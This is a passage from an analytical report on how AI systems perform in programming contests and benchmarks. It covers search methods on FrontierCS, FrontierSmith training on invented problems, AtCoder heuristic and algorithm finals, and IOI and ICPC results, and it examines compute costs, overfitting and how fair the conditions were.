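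The same paper compares four search methods on the 172 algorithmic problems of FrontierCS. Each used GPT-5 and made 50 calls to it per problem:

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 20.64 | 0 |
| GEPA | 43.04 | 33.68 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 47.79 | 46.22 |
| OpenEvolve | 50.75 | 56.37 |
| AdaEvolve | 61.33 | 75.15 |

GPT-5's median score with a single call was zero, so at least half of its first programs earned nothing. With AdaEvolve, it scored 75 or more on half the problems. Its mean with AdaEvolve was almost twice the 33.12 that Gemini 3.0 Pro, the leader in January, scored with a single attempt. The gap between GPT-5's mean and the reference solutions' average of 86.99 shrank from 66 points to 26, even though GPT-5 was by then no longer the strongest model available.

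The single-call figure may belong to another model, because it matches GPT-5.1 Thinking's score on the January leaderboard, where GPT-5 Thinking scored 23.10. The improvement is very large with either figure.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from evolution. The best of five independent attempts by GPT-5 Thinking already averaged 39.73, and 50 calls with GEPA, a method first developed for improving prompts, scored only about three points more. The comparison doesn't include the best of 50 independent attempts, which might have scored higher than GEPA. The four search methods are easier to compare with each other because they all made the same number of calls. AdaEvolve's 18-point lead over GEPA must come from how it used those calls or from chance.

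*TurboEvolve* (2026), which presents another search system, notes that results can vary so much between runs that checking whether an improvement is reliable becomes expensive. An average over 172 problems varies much less than the result on a single problem. If repeating the search typically changed the score on a problem by 20 points, chance would move the average by only about 1.5 points. AdaEvolve's 10.6-point lead over OpenEvolve is therefore probably real, but the three-point gap between OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve may be due to chance.

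In *EvoX*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let the search strategy itself evolve. Their system begins by choosing parent programs at random. If the best score has risen too little after a fixed number of steps, a language model writes a new strategy, using the record of what earlier strategies achieved. The new strategy keeps the existing population of programs but may change how the system selects parents, or whether it asks for small refinements or a complete redesign.

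EvoX reached a median of 75.5 on the same 172 problems, while the best of the earlier open systems it was compared with reached 56.2. AdaEvolve was not in that comparison, but its median of 75.15 is practically the same as EvoX's. Liu and colleagues report a budget of 100 steps for all the open systems, twice the number of calls in the AdaEvolve experiment, so there is no sign that evolving the whole strategy worked better than adjusting a few settings. The earlier systems' best median also barely differed between the two papers, so if the budgets really were different, the second 50 steps added almost nothing to it.

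### Training on invented problems

None of these methods changes the model, so the search starts over on each new problem. Training could improve the first program a model writes, but there are few open-ended problems to train on. FrontierCS and ALE-Bench together have about 280, and they are no longer a fair test for a model that has trained on them. *FrontierSmith* (He, Mang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns existing exact-answer problems into new open-ended ones.

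It starts with a collection of 47,136 contest problems and asks a language model to remove the known best answer from some of them. There are several ways to do this:

- Change the goal. One classic problem asks whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true together. The new version asks for a way to satisfy them with as few true variables as possible.
- Restrict the output. Finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points is easy, but becomes NP-hard if each point may have only a limited number of connections.
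- Widen the range of inputs. There is a fast way to find the largest set of unconnected points in a network that splits into two sides with links only between them. Nobody knows a fast way for networks in general.

A new problem is of little use if everyone would solve it the same way, so the system has one model write ten solutions to each candidate problem and another judge whether each pair uses the same strategy. The share of pairs that differ is the problem's "idea divergence". If six solutions were greedy and four used simulated annealing, 24 of the 45 pairs would differ, giving a score of 0.53. Ten of the finished problems averaged 0.42, close to the 0.40 for FrontierCS problems and three times the 0.14 for difficult exact-answer problems.

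Separate agents then write the test inputs and the scorer, and each checks its work against the other's. The scorer compares each solution with a simple baseline program, so it doesn't need an expert solution. It divides the improvement over the baseline by the larger of the two results. If the baseline finds a route of 100 blocks, a route of 80 blocks would score 0.20, and a route no shorter than the baseline's would score zero.

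He and colleagues made 200 problems in this way and used them to train two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B (about 9 and 27 billion parameters). During training, the model writes eight programs for each problem and becomes more likely to write programs like the higher-scoring ones. If all eight failed under pass-or-fail marking, the model would learn nothing from them, but a quality score can often still rank them.

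These are the average scores over five attempts, with no feedback between attempts. The ALE-Bench figures are performances on the lite set.

| Training problems | 9B, FrontierCS | 9B, ALE-Bench | 27B, FrontierCS | 27B, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 327 | 7.70 | 353 |
| 200 exact-answer problems | 5.38 | 397 | 11.20 | 529 |
| 172 FrontierCS problems | 11.17 | 558 | 13.98 | 544 |
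| 200 FrontierSmith problems | 10.62 | 634 | 19.82 | 662 |
| FrontierCS problems, random rewards | 3.04 | 377 | – | – |

Training on the invented problems raised the smaller model's score by 8.82 points on FrontierCS and 306 on ALE-Bench, and the larger model's by 12.12 and 309. The larger model's FrontierCS score was then close to GPT-5.1 Thinking's 20.64. On ALE-Bench, both trained models still scored far below the average human contestant.

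The gains are somewhat overstated. He et al. tested each model after every ten training steps and reported the best result for each measure, which gave the trained models ten chances to do well. The run with random rewards gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Its rewards carried no information about the programs, yet its best results were 1.2 and 50 points above the untrained model's. Most of the improvement remains after subtracting these amounts. The paper also gives 327.22 as both the average and the best-of-five result for the smaller model's ALE-Bench baseline. The two can be equal only if all five attempts did equally well on every problem, so one of them is probably an error.

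The comparison with exact-answer training is more informative, because those models had the same ten chances and the same number of problems. Training on the invented problems produced clearly better averages on both benchmarks. But when He and colleagues counted the best of five attempts on ALE-Bench, the two larger models scored almost the same, 938 and 923. Training on open-ended problems may have made good programs more common without making the best ones much better.

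### Beating a winning program two years later

In 2026, Liang and colleagues reported that a coding agent using Claude Opus 5 had beaten the program that won AHC039. The agent worked on its program in 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. Each session started with the code and notes from the previous one, but no memory of the conversation. The final test used the contest's 150 official inputs, which the agent did not see while working.

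The researchers tested whether a short statement of values in the agent's instructions affected its work. In one version, "openness", they told the agent to prefer bold changes, such as a new algorithm, to small adjustments, and to keep developing several approaches. Ten runs with this statement averaged 571,927, which is 0.9% more than the winner's 566,997. Ten runs without any values averaged 550,220. In another version, "conservation", they recommended small, well-tested steps. Those runs averaged 511,544, and all of them scored below every "openness" run.

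The "conservation" runs, after up to seven and a half hours of work, also averaged less than Claude Opus 5's single-response entry on the leaderboard, so repeated revision does not guarantee a good program. The agent without values did about as well as the leaderboard's 16 responses, at a little over half the cost. Only the agent told to try something different averaged more than the human winner. This agrees with the AdaEvolve result, where suggesting a new method mattered more than any other part of the system. But bold changes do not help on every task. On the game 2048, one of the study's five other tasks, the agent given "openness" did slightly worse than the one without values.

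The agent's win is much weaker evidence of how it compares with people than a win in a live contest would be. The human winner had four hours with a problem nobody had seen before, while the agent had almost twice as long. Liang and colleagues recorded no web searches by the agent, but its underlying model may have learned the winner's published method in training. They mark the human score in their table as not directly comparable.

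The margin is also small enough that minor differences, such as a faster processor, could matter. "Openness" was the best of six sets of instructions, and the researchers could identify it only after seeing the results. However, they reported the average of ten runs rather than the best one, which scored 578,866. The result shows that an agent can now regularly write a program for this problem that is as good as the contest winner's, but not that the agent would have won the contest itself.

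AHC039 has also become a standard exercise for AI systems, and researchers are more likely to publish a system that does well on it. *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, which keeps training a model while the model works on the problem, scored 567,062, only 65 points above the human winner. A new contest would be a much better test of any of these systems.

### Costs and the risk of fitting the tests

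Improving results through search quickly becomes expensive. At $100 per problem, running ALE-Agent on all 40 ALE-Bench problems would cost about $4,000. A later version won a single contest, AHC058, and Sakana AI put the computing cost of that entry at $1,300. Using a better model can cost less. On the lite set, o4-mini-high in the plain loop averaged 1,411 for $7.22 per problem, while Gemini 2.5 Pro with ALE-Agent's expert instructions averaged 1,264 for $11.12.

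Running the programs also takes processor time. If each program uses two seconds on each of 50 public inputs, testing 1,000 programs takes about 28 hours of processor time. A system with a four-hour limit would need at least seven processors working in parallel. The amount of computation also limits how often research groups can repeat an experiment. Comparing four search methods on FrontierCS with 50 calls per problem takes 34,400 calls, not counting repeat runs to check whether the results were due to luck.

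Another problem is that the more programs a system tests on the same inputs, the more its best public score reflects a lucky match with those inputs. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good, but each one's score on the public tests is off by about 1% in either direction, because the inputs happen to suit it or not. The highest-scoring program will look about 3.2% better than it really is. With ten programs, the expected error is only about 1.5%.

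ALE-Bench computes final scores on private tests, so fitting the public tests too closely can only lower a system's final score. The system can reduce this loss by comparing its last few candidates on newly generated inputs, which takes little compute once the programs exist. The FrontierCS search results are less protected against overfitting. AdaEvolve returns the program with the highest score in its archives, and if the published score comes from the same test cases, it is slightly too high. The reference solutions don't have this advantage, because nobody chose them from 50 candidates by their scores on those tests.

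## Live heuristic contests between AI systems and people

In a live contest, an AI system receives a new problem at the same moment as the human entrants and has the same deadline. Nobody can have published a solution in advance, and the organisers run the final tests. These are the main results from heuristic contests, along with one from a contest that set an AI's score as the mark to beat:

| Date | Contest | Time allowed | Human field | AI system's result |
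|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2025 | AHC047 | 4 hours | More than 1,000 | 21st |
| 16 July 2025 | AWTF 2025 | 10 hours | 12 | 2nd |
| 14 December 2025 | AHC058 | 4 hours | 804 | 1st |
| 2026 | One problem in Berkeley's Calico contest | – | More than 2,000 | Behind one human submission |
| July 2026 | AWTF 2026 | 2 days | 12 | 1st |

### ALE-Agent enters regular contests

With AtCoder's permission, Sakana AI entered ALE-Agent in ordinary AHC contests under the same rules as everyone else. The agent finished 154th in AHC046. In AHC047 it finished 21st, in the top 2%.

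Sakana AI attributes much of the second result to the agent's steady work on an annealing program. The agent gave the program more varied and more efficient changes to try, which moved the agent from 82nd place to 21st. It also estimated the score with the Poisson distribution, a formula for how often rare events occur, because this was faster than calculating the score in full.

The four-hour format suited this way of working because, by Sakana AI's estimate, AI systems of the time could revise a program about 100 times in that period. The agent had more trouble designing algorithms when this required running experiments and studying how the program behaved.

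### The 2025 World Tour Finals

The 2025 heuristic final lasted ten hours. The day before, *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025) confirmed that OpenAI would sponsor the event and enter an AI system in an exhibition match called "Humans vs AI". AtCoder had invited the human finalists based on its 2024 ranking, so the system faced a much stronger field than ALE-Agent had.

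AtCoder gave everyone identical hardware and made entrants wait five minutes between submissions, according to heise's *AI loses in coding duel*. This limited each entrant to about 120 submissions. The model worked for the full ten hours without human help, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. OpenAI did not reveal which model it used, but heise describes it as comparable to o3.

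The South Korean journalist 홍 (2026) describes the problem in *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*. A program had to send robots on a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. Before the robots set off, it could divide them into groups and add walls. It could then move them one at a time or in groups.

Suppose 20 robots each stand 15 squares from their destinations. Moving them one at a time takes 300 commands. Moving them as a group takes far fewer commands, because each one moves every robot one square in the same direction. But robots that always move together keep the same relative positions, which may not match the arrangement of their destinations. A well-placed wall can change those positions by holding one robot back while the others move.

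The winner was Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and once helped OpenAI build an AI that played the video game Dota 2. He decided that ten hours was too short to write a program that designed the groups, routes and walls together. His program put the robots in a single group, moved them along a set route and searched for better wall positions. At the end, it moved each robot that had missed its destination individually. Psyho explained afterwards that he prefers simple methods because he can test and change them quickly, and wastes less time if the idea turns out to be wrong.

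OpenAI's model started strongly, briefly lost first place, regained it and then fell behind Psyho near the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 points for Psyho and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a lead of 9.5%. No other finalist scored more than the model.

The 9.5% is a difference in points, so Psyho's program did not necessarily use 9.5% fewer commands. Entrants aimed to use few commands, but a higher score was better, so AtCoder must have converted command counts into points. If the conversion compared entrants with one another, as it does in some AHC contests, the margin also depended on who else took part.

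Yoichi Iwata, who runs AtCoder's heuristic contests, thought the AI was excellent at raw optimisation but still behind people in creative heuristics, according to Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals*. Psyho's account fits this view, since his most important decision was to leave most of the problem's options unused. He recalled that other finalists filled several sheets of paper with calculations while he had one sheet with a few scribbles, and he credited intuition built over some 20 years of contests.

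The explanation is plausible, but it comes from one contest and from people who already knew the result. A direct test would be to give the model Psyho's simplification and see whether it caught up. The polyomino experiment with GPT-5 worked this way. Psyho warned against drawing firm conclusions from a single contest. He also said that one of the AI's strengths was its ability to try many changes at once.

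### AHC058: machines that build machines

ALE-Agent won its first contest, AHC058, five months later. Each program had to plan 500 steps of production in an apple business. Some machines produced apples, others built those machines, and the program decided which ones to upgrade and in what order.

A simplified version shows why the order matters. Suppose every machine makes one item per turn, and a new machine starts work on the turn after it appears. One machine of each kind then leads to this many apples by the end:

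| Turns left | Apple machine | Builder of apple machines | Builder of builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The machine furthest removed from making apples is the best investment early in the game and the worst towards the end. The contest problem was even harder because the program also had to decide which of several series of machines to build up.

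That decision is hard to correct with small changes. If a plan spends 100 steps on the wrong series, moving one step to the right series takes investment from machines that are already productive and puts it where it achieves little on its own. Output falls, and may keep falling until many more steps have been moved. An annealing program that changes one step at a time would have to accept a long run of worse plans to reach the better one.

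The organisers therefore expected contestants' programs to first compare many overall plans using a quick method, such as a greedy algorithm or beam search, and then refine the most promising ones with simulated annealing.

ALE-Agent's program also began with a greedy plan and refined it by annealing, but it could still change the overall plan while annealing. Besides altering one step or swapping two, it could make three kinds of large change, each of which rebuilt a big part of the plan with a greedy method. This method included a rule that Sakana AI calls "virtual power", which gave machines a value before they had started working. A greedy program that counts only immediate output would otherwise tend not to invest in them. The agent also wrote a very fast simulation of the factory.

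The agent made its first submission two hours into the four-hour contest and immediately took the provisional lead. It then traded the lead with a contestant called yosupo, regained it about two and a half hours into the contest and kept it to the end. The agent finished ahead of all 804 people. Second place went to yosupo, whom AtCoder later invited to the 2026 final.

Sakana AI describes the winning method as a novel algorithm that the agent discovered on its own, which is partly right. Iwata said the agent had gone beyond what the organisers expected, whereas in earlier contests it had usually chosen a method they had foreseen and carried it out very well. But Iwata also noted that yosupo's program used large changes to escape from poor plans, so a person had reached the same main idea in the same four hours. Iwata thought the agent's advantage came from the greater variety of its rebuilt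 plans.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem and ranks 24th in the world in AHC contests, had expected it to be difficult for language models. He thought a high score would require insight from experiments, which models tend to lack. He did not find that insight in the agent's logs, and he judged that people had still done better on the greedy part. The agent had instead tried a huge number of promising variations and found an annealing method that made up for this.

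Most of the $1,300 that Sakana AI spent on the entry went on model fees. The agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, or 20 calls a minute at about 20 cents each. The entry cost little for a winning program, though Sakana AI had also spent many months developing the agent.

ALE-Agent won one AHC contest, but Sakana AI calculated a rating of 2,592 from the agent's results up to then, which would place it 66th among active contestants. AtCoder's formula emphasises a contestant's best results, so the agent's typical performance was probably lower than that rating suggests.

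### An AI score to beat at Berkeley

In 2026, the FrontierCS team placed an open-ended optimisation problem in Calico, a programming contest at the University of California, Berkeley. Contestants earned points on the problem only if they beat a frontier AI. According to the team's blog, Frontier-CS, more than 2,000 people took part in the contest, and one submission beat the strongest AI agent.

The result is striking because the same team had designed its benchmark around problems where experts were far ahead of models. But 2,000 contestants at a university contest are very different from 12 invited finalists. The contestants had other problems to solve, and many may not have attempted this one. If 100 people made a serious attempt, the one who beat the agent was one in 100 rather than one in 2,000.

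The agent may also have had far more time than the contestants, since its score served as their target and it presumably worked on the problem before the contest opened. The experiment is better evidence that few students can beat a strong agent during a contest than that the agent would have won under the same conditions.

### The 2026 World Tour Finals

For the 2026 final, AtCoder extended the contest to two days and closed submissions from 22:00 on the first day to 08:00 on the second. It doubled the first prize to a million yen. A winner who also beat OpenAI's system would have received another 600,000 yen, which AtCoder called the Humanity Prevails Award.

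The 12 finalists had ratings from 2,904 to 3,332, all in AtCoder's highest band. In the profiles on AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists*, nikaj, the highest rated, gave "Not letting AI win" as an aim for the contest, and yosupo said ChatGPT Pro was now among the competitive programmers they respected. At least three finalists had also competed in 2025, including terry_u16, who had finished second among the human contestants that year. Psyho, the only person who had beaten OpenAI's earlier system, was not a finalist in 2026 and so did not face the new one.

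OpenAI's system won easily. Psyho, who followed the contest, wrote that it had "completely demolished" the human competitors. The size of the victory is hard to quantify, according to Understanding AI. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that the exact number was hard to predict.

Expressing the margin in days is useful because points in a heuristic contest have no fixed meaning, but it can make a moderate difference in scores look very large. Contestants usually make their biggest gains early. Suppose a contestant's score rises by 5% each time the total working time doubles. After two days, catching up with a program that is 5% ahead would take two more days. If the program were 10.25% ahead, it would take six. Psyho's guess is therefore compatible with a lead in points similar to the one he had in 2025, or with a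 much larger one.

The organisers had chosen a problem designed to favour people. They may have looked for conditions under which ALE-Agent had struggled earlier: long contests, problems unsuited to annealing, and problems that required careful experiments. But favouring people in this way requires predicting what an AI will find difficult, and Nochide's prediction about AHC058 had been wrong. The choice of problem makes it unlikely that OpenAI's system won because the organisers had accidentally picked something ideal for it, but it does not establish that people had an advantage.

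The system was also closer to a public product than in 2025. According to The Decoder, Minaiev, the OpenAI researcher who described its small harness, said during the algorithm final that the model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release that week. Minaiev also said the system had no internet access. If the same system played both finals, it could not have looked up methods during the heuristic contest either. It won the algorithm final the day after the heuristic contest, and AtCoder gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

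### How equal the conditions were

Live contests use new problems, which rules out contamination, the main doubt about AI results on AHC039. They also compare the system with people competing at the same time for prizes and ratings, rather than with a reference program that an expert wrote without the same deadline.

Public entry also gives some protection against selective reporting. AtCoder announced OpenAI's participation in the 2025 final before it began, so the company could not have hidden a bad result. ALE-Agent's contest history is public on AtCoder, including its 154th place. By contrast, a research group that tests a system privately on an old problem can run it several times and publish only the best result.

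People and AI systems have the same time limit in a live contest, but they can do different amounts of work within it. ALE-Agent made 4,773 model calls during AHC058, a four-hour contest. If each call had taken five minutes, the calls would have added up to almost 400 hours. AtCoder can run everyone's finished programs on the same type of machine, but that does not equalise the computing power used to run a large language model during the contest.

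Sakana AI published its number of calls and its costs. OpenAI has disclosed neither the number of attempts nor the amount of computation for its entries, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the 2026 victory cost hundreds of dollars or hundreds of thousands. This makes it harder to judge whether a similar system could replace a team of optimisation experts at a reasonable price. It also makes the two finals harder to compare, because OpenAI's improvement between 2025 and 2026 may have come from a better model, more computation or both.

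Unlike AI systems, human contestants get tired. Psyho slept about ten hours in the three days around the 2025 final and said he was completely exhausted. The overnight break in 2026 let finalists sleep, but AtCoder's published rule stopped only submissions during those hours. An AI system could have kept testing programs all night unless another rule prohibited it.

Each of these contests also had only one problem. ALE-Agent moved from 154th to 21st place between two consecutive contests, which shows how much a result can change with the problem. It is hard to tell from a single victory whether a system would win half of all possible finals or 95% of them, because the stronger system is only 1.9 times as likely to win any one final.

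Winning a final is still a demanding standard. A system exactly as good as each of the 12 finalists would win only one contest in 13 on average, because it would have to beat all 12 at once. A wide margin is further evidence, since a system only slightly better than the finalists would rarely win by several days' work. The 2026 result and the win in AHC058 together make it unlikely that the AI systems succeeded through luck with a single problem, but the results come from different systems and don't show how often either would win.

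OpenAI's sponsorship is a reason for caution because the company helped fund an event that could advertise its product, but there is little sign that this influenced the results. AtCoder wrote the 2025 problem and ran the tests, and OpenAI's system lost. In 2026, AtCoder chose a problem meant to favour human contestants and offered a large bonus to anyone who beat OpenAI's system. The sponsorship matters more for what the public learned afterwards, since an independent organiser could have required OpenAI to disclose its computing budget as a condition of entry.

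### AtCoder considers separate divisions

A month after the 2026 final, AtCoder was asking contestants how AI should fit into its regular contests. In its *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026), open until 17 August, the company wrote that some paid AI services could now work alone from a problem statement for a long time, writing, testing and improving programs. It worried that contestants' own ideas would count for less and that results would depend on how much people could pay.

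AtCoder proposed dividing the long contests into a "human only" division and a "with AI" division. Entrants in both would work on the same problem and appear in the same standings, marked by division, but the divisions would have separate ratings. Entrants in the "with AI" division could use publicly available AI services. They could not use specialised systems such as ALE-Agent, or scripts that automatically generate, run and improve solutions, because AtCoder wants the contest to be about solving problems rather than building AI systems.

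Short contests would remain closed to generative AI, except for minor uses such as code completion and translation. AtCoder explained that on ordinary short problems, the expensive AI services already left people little room to contribute their own ideas. This suggests that AI could by then perform strongly in four-hour contests without a purpose-built agent like the one that won AHC058.

If contestants can use AI freely, a model's rank among them no longer shows how it compares with people working alone. The proposed separate divisions would preserve that comparison, provided that online entrants followed the rules. They would also show how well people do with general AI services on the same problem, although people who chose the "with AI" division might differ in skill from those who did not. For onsite contests, including the AWTF, AtCoder was considering either banning generative AI or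 limiting it much more strictly than in the online "with AI" division.

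## Contests with exact answers

In 2025, models already did well on problems with exact answers but scored low on FrontierCS and ALE-Bench. This suggests that models master exact problems before open-ended ones. That order is plausible because exact problems have a clear target and developers can train models on thousands of old contest problems. If it is right, AI systems should have caught up with the best people in exact-answer contests well before they did so in heuristic contests.

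### Olympiads and the ICPC in 2025

In February 2025, OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the best human contestants on Codeforces, a website that runs exact-answer contests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) bases the estimate on simulated entries in 12 contests and notes that the very best contestants still solved more problems. That August, an OpenAI system entered the online track of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025).

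The ICPC World Finals followed in September. Teams of three students share one computer and have five hours for 12 problems, and a program must pass every hidden test to count. OpenAI's system solved all 12. St. Petersburg State University won the human contest with 11, according to the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025).

OpenAI's system solved 11 problems on the first submission for each and the hardest problem on the ninth, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). It therefore made 20 submissions for 12 problems, while the St. Petersburg team made 21 for 11 and solved its last problem two minutes before the end. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, including one that no human team solved.

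OpenAI's system combined GPT-5 with an experimental reasoning model, which chose the programs to submit. GPT-5 produced correct answers to 11 of the 12 problems. Three months later, GPT-5 Thinking averaged 10.87 points out of 100 on the algorithmic problems in FrontierCS.

The test conditions differed as much as the problems, so these two results support the idea less strongly than they seem to. At the ICPC, the system could compile and test its programs and try again after a rejection, while in FrontierCS the model had to submit one program without running it. AdaEvolve later gave GPT-5 feedback and 50 calls per problem, and GPT-5 averaged 61 on a larger set of FrontierCS problems.

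*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) falls between these conditions because it allowed several attempts but gave no feedback. It tested 34 models on 403 problems from 72 olympiad contests held between 2023 and 2025. Each model wrote eight programs per problem, and the best one counted.

| Model | Human contestants outscored, on average | Contests with a gold-medal score | Problems fully solved |
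|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.9% | 50% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 32% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0% | 4% | 18% |

In the 2026 conference summary of *LiveOIBench*, GPT-5 is still the best model, and models struggle most when a problem requires a clever new plan. AtCoder's Yoichi Iwata said something similar about OpenAI's system after the 2025 heuristic final.

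GPT-5 placed about as high among olympiad contestants as o4-mini-high did on ALE-Bench, where o4-mini-high's average performance after four hours of self-refinement was in the top 22.3%. The percentiles are not directly comparable, because olympiad contestants are selected school students, while anyone can enter an AHC contest. Still, there is little sign that models with several attempts were far better at problems with exact answers than at open-ended ones.

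### GenCorrect at IOI 2026

The 2026 olympiad took place in Tashkent in August, with 375 participants (Zhong, 2026, *IOI 2026*). During the contest, researchers at NVIDIA ran their system, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, on the same problems. It scored 535.4 out of 600 points. The top human score was 498.27, and the gold medal threshold was 361.12.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system had the contestants' time limits, no internet access and at most 50 submissions per problem. The olympiad did not supervise the run, so the result is unofficial.

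An IOI problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks such as solving it for small inputs or for a special case. The score for a problem is the sum of the best results on each subtask, even if they come from different submissions. If one program earns 20 points on small inputs and another earns 30 on a special case, the total is 50.

NVIDIA's harness, GenCorrect, works in rounds:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs for the problem, and the harness discards those that do not compile.
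2. The harness picks up to ten programs that differ as much as possible, repeatedly adding the one least similar to those already picked. It groups the remaining programs around these ten and submits the most promising program from each group.
3. The judge returns each program's subtask scores.
4. The harness gives the model the best score so far on every subtask, along with three earlier programs. It chooses these to preserve what already works, help with the unsolved subtasks and keep the approaches varied. The model then writes the next batch.

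Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of the system averaged 304 points with one program per problem, 344 after the first round and 502 after the fifth.

Feedback seems to have helped a great deal, but the same model scored 505 when it wrote 200 independent programs per problem and the researchers scored them all. GenCorrect needed only a quarter as many submissions to reach almost the same score, which kept it within the olympiad's limit, but it wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem to do so.

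For the live contest, the team stored the model's parameters at lower precision so that it could write more programs. This made it 3.7 times as fast but reduced its single-program score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200. The harness ran them on test inputs from generators that the model had written, then submitted the ten that ranked highest.

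The system used up to 760 GPUs at once, and Ficek and colleagues acknowledge that it did not compete with equal resources. Luck also played some part, as five later runs of the standard version averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with at least one scoring slightly below the top contestant.

By November, the strongest models no longer needed such an elaborate harness. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), updated on 19 November, lists Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 100% on problems from three olympiads. Both used OpenCode, a general-purpose coding harness. They could compile and test their programs, but they received no scores from the judge and had to submit a single program per problem. This is stricter than the olympiad, where contestants can combine subtask scores from different submissions.

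The models may have seen some of the older problems during training, but the 2026 problems became public only after training. Full marks on the 2026 problems are about 102 points above the best contestant's score. The average cost per problem was $5.31 for Gemini 4 Argon and $6.50 for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers can no longer use the test to tell which of the two models is better, and this kind of saturation led them to build open-ended benchmarks.

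### The 2026 algorithm final

The AWTF algorithm final in July 2026 was a harder test than the olympiad. It had five problems and lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026) lists the same length for a public contest with the same problems. The finalists included tourist, who leads the ranking with a rating of 3,797, according to AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026).

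OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best human score was 4,300, by tour1st, a different contestant from tourist. Problems A and B were worth 900 points each, C was worth 1,500, and D and E were worth 2,500 each. A score of 4,300 requires solving A, B and either D or E. The Decoder reports that no human solved C or E, so tour1st must have solved D. Understanding AI also reports that there were two problems that none of the 12 finalists solved.

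The system and the finalists had trouble with different problems. The system solved D after several failed attempts and about three hours, while at least one person solved it during the contest. The system solved C much faster, although no finalist solved it. The finalists may have spent little time on C, however, because D and E were each worth 1,000 points more.

Borys Minaiev, the OpenAI researcher who described the system's harness, had expected it to solve every problem. But he said D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen, and that the team could not have solved most of the five problems six months earlier. Psyho, who had won the 2025 heuristic final, noticed that earlier AI systems either found a solution quickly or made no progress, whereas this one worked on D for hours until it succeeded.

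### Which kind of contest came first

The live results do not follow one order:

| Date | Exact-answer contests | Heuristic contests |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | No OpenAI entry in the AWTF algorithm final | OpenAI's system second in the AWTF |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's system sixth at the IOI | – |
| September 2025 | OpenAI's system solves 12 of 12 at the ICPC | – |
| December 2025 | – | ALE-Agent first in AHC058 |
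| July 2026 | OpenAI's system first in the AWTF | OpenAI's system first in the AWTF |
| August 2026 | NVIDIA's system beats the top human score at the IOI | – |

OpenAI's system finished second in AtCoder's heuristic final in July 2025, but its models "weren't good enough" for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models did better in contests with exact answers. *Exhausted man defeats AI model in world coding championship* (2025) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the heuristic result the first top-three finish by an AI in a premier coding or mathematics contest. The spokesperson placed models like o3 only among the top 100 in such contests.

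OpenAI did not enter the 2025 algorithm final, so there is no score to show how far behind its models were. It is also easier to get a respectable place in a heuristic contest with an incomplete idea, because any valid program receives a score. In the algorithm final, a system with promising but incomplete solutions to all five problems would score zero.

The ICPC results fit the idea better, because OpenAI's system solved every problem there three months before ALE-Agent won a heuristic contest. But the ICPC gives university teams five hours for 12 problems, while the AWTF gives some of the world's best individual contestants seven hours for five. A system can therefore solve every ICPC problem and still solve very few at the AWTF.

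The idea therefore doesn't hold as a general rule. AI systems beat the best university teams on exact problems before they won a heuristic contest, but they also came second in the world's strongest heuristic final a year before they won the corresponding algorithm final. The difficulty of the problems and the test conditions mattered at least as much as whether the answers were exact.

### What a search can learn from a result

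One reason for the mixed order is that the two kinds of contest give a search different information. An exact checker only accepts or rejects a program. If it accepts one and the tests are thorough, the search is over. A rejection doesn't show whether the program needs only a small correction.

Such a checker still works well when a model makes many attempts. If 1% of a model's programs are correct, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one, and 300 have a 95% chance. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a small model that solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC final this way, with up to 1,000 programs per problem. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, the same model solved only 42% of those problems with a single program.

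Contest rules discourage submitting many programs for the same problem in the hope that one is correct. At the ICPC, each rejected submission adds 20 minutes to a team's penalty time if the team later solves the problem, so 99 rejections would add 33 hours. The penalty only breaks ties between teams that have solved the same number of problems, but the five-hour limit also restricts how many programs a system can try.

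A quality score ranks imperfect programs, so the search can keep the best one and improve it. But the search can get stuck, as it did at 36 blocks in the delivery van example, and it has no definite stopping point.

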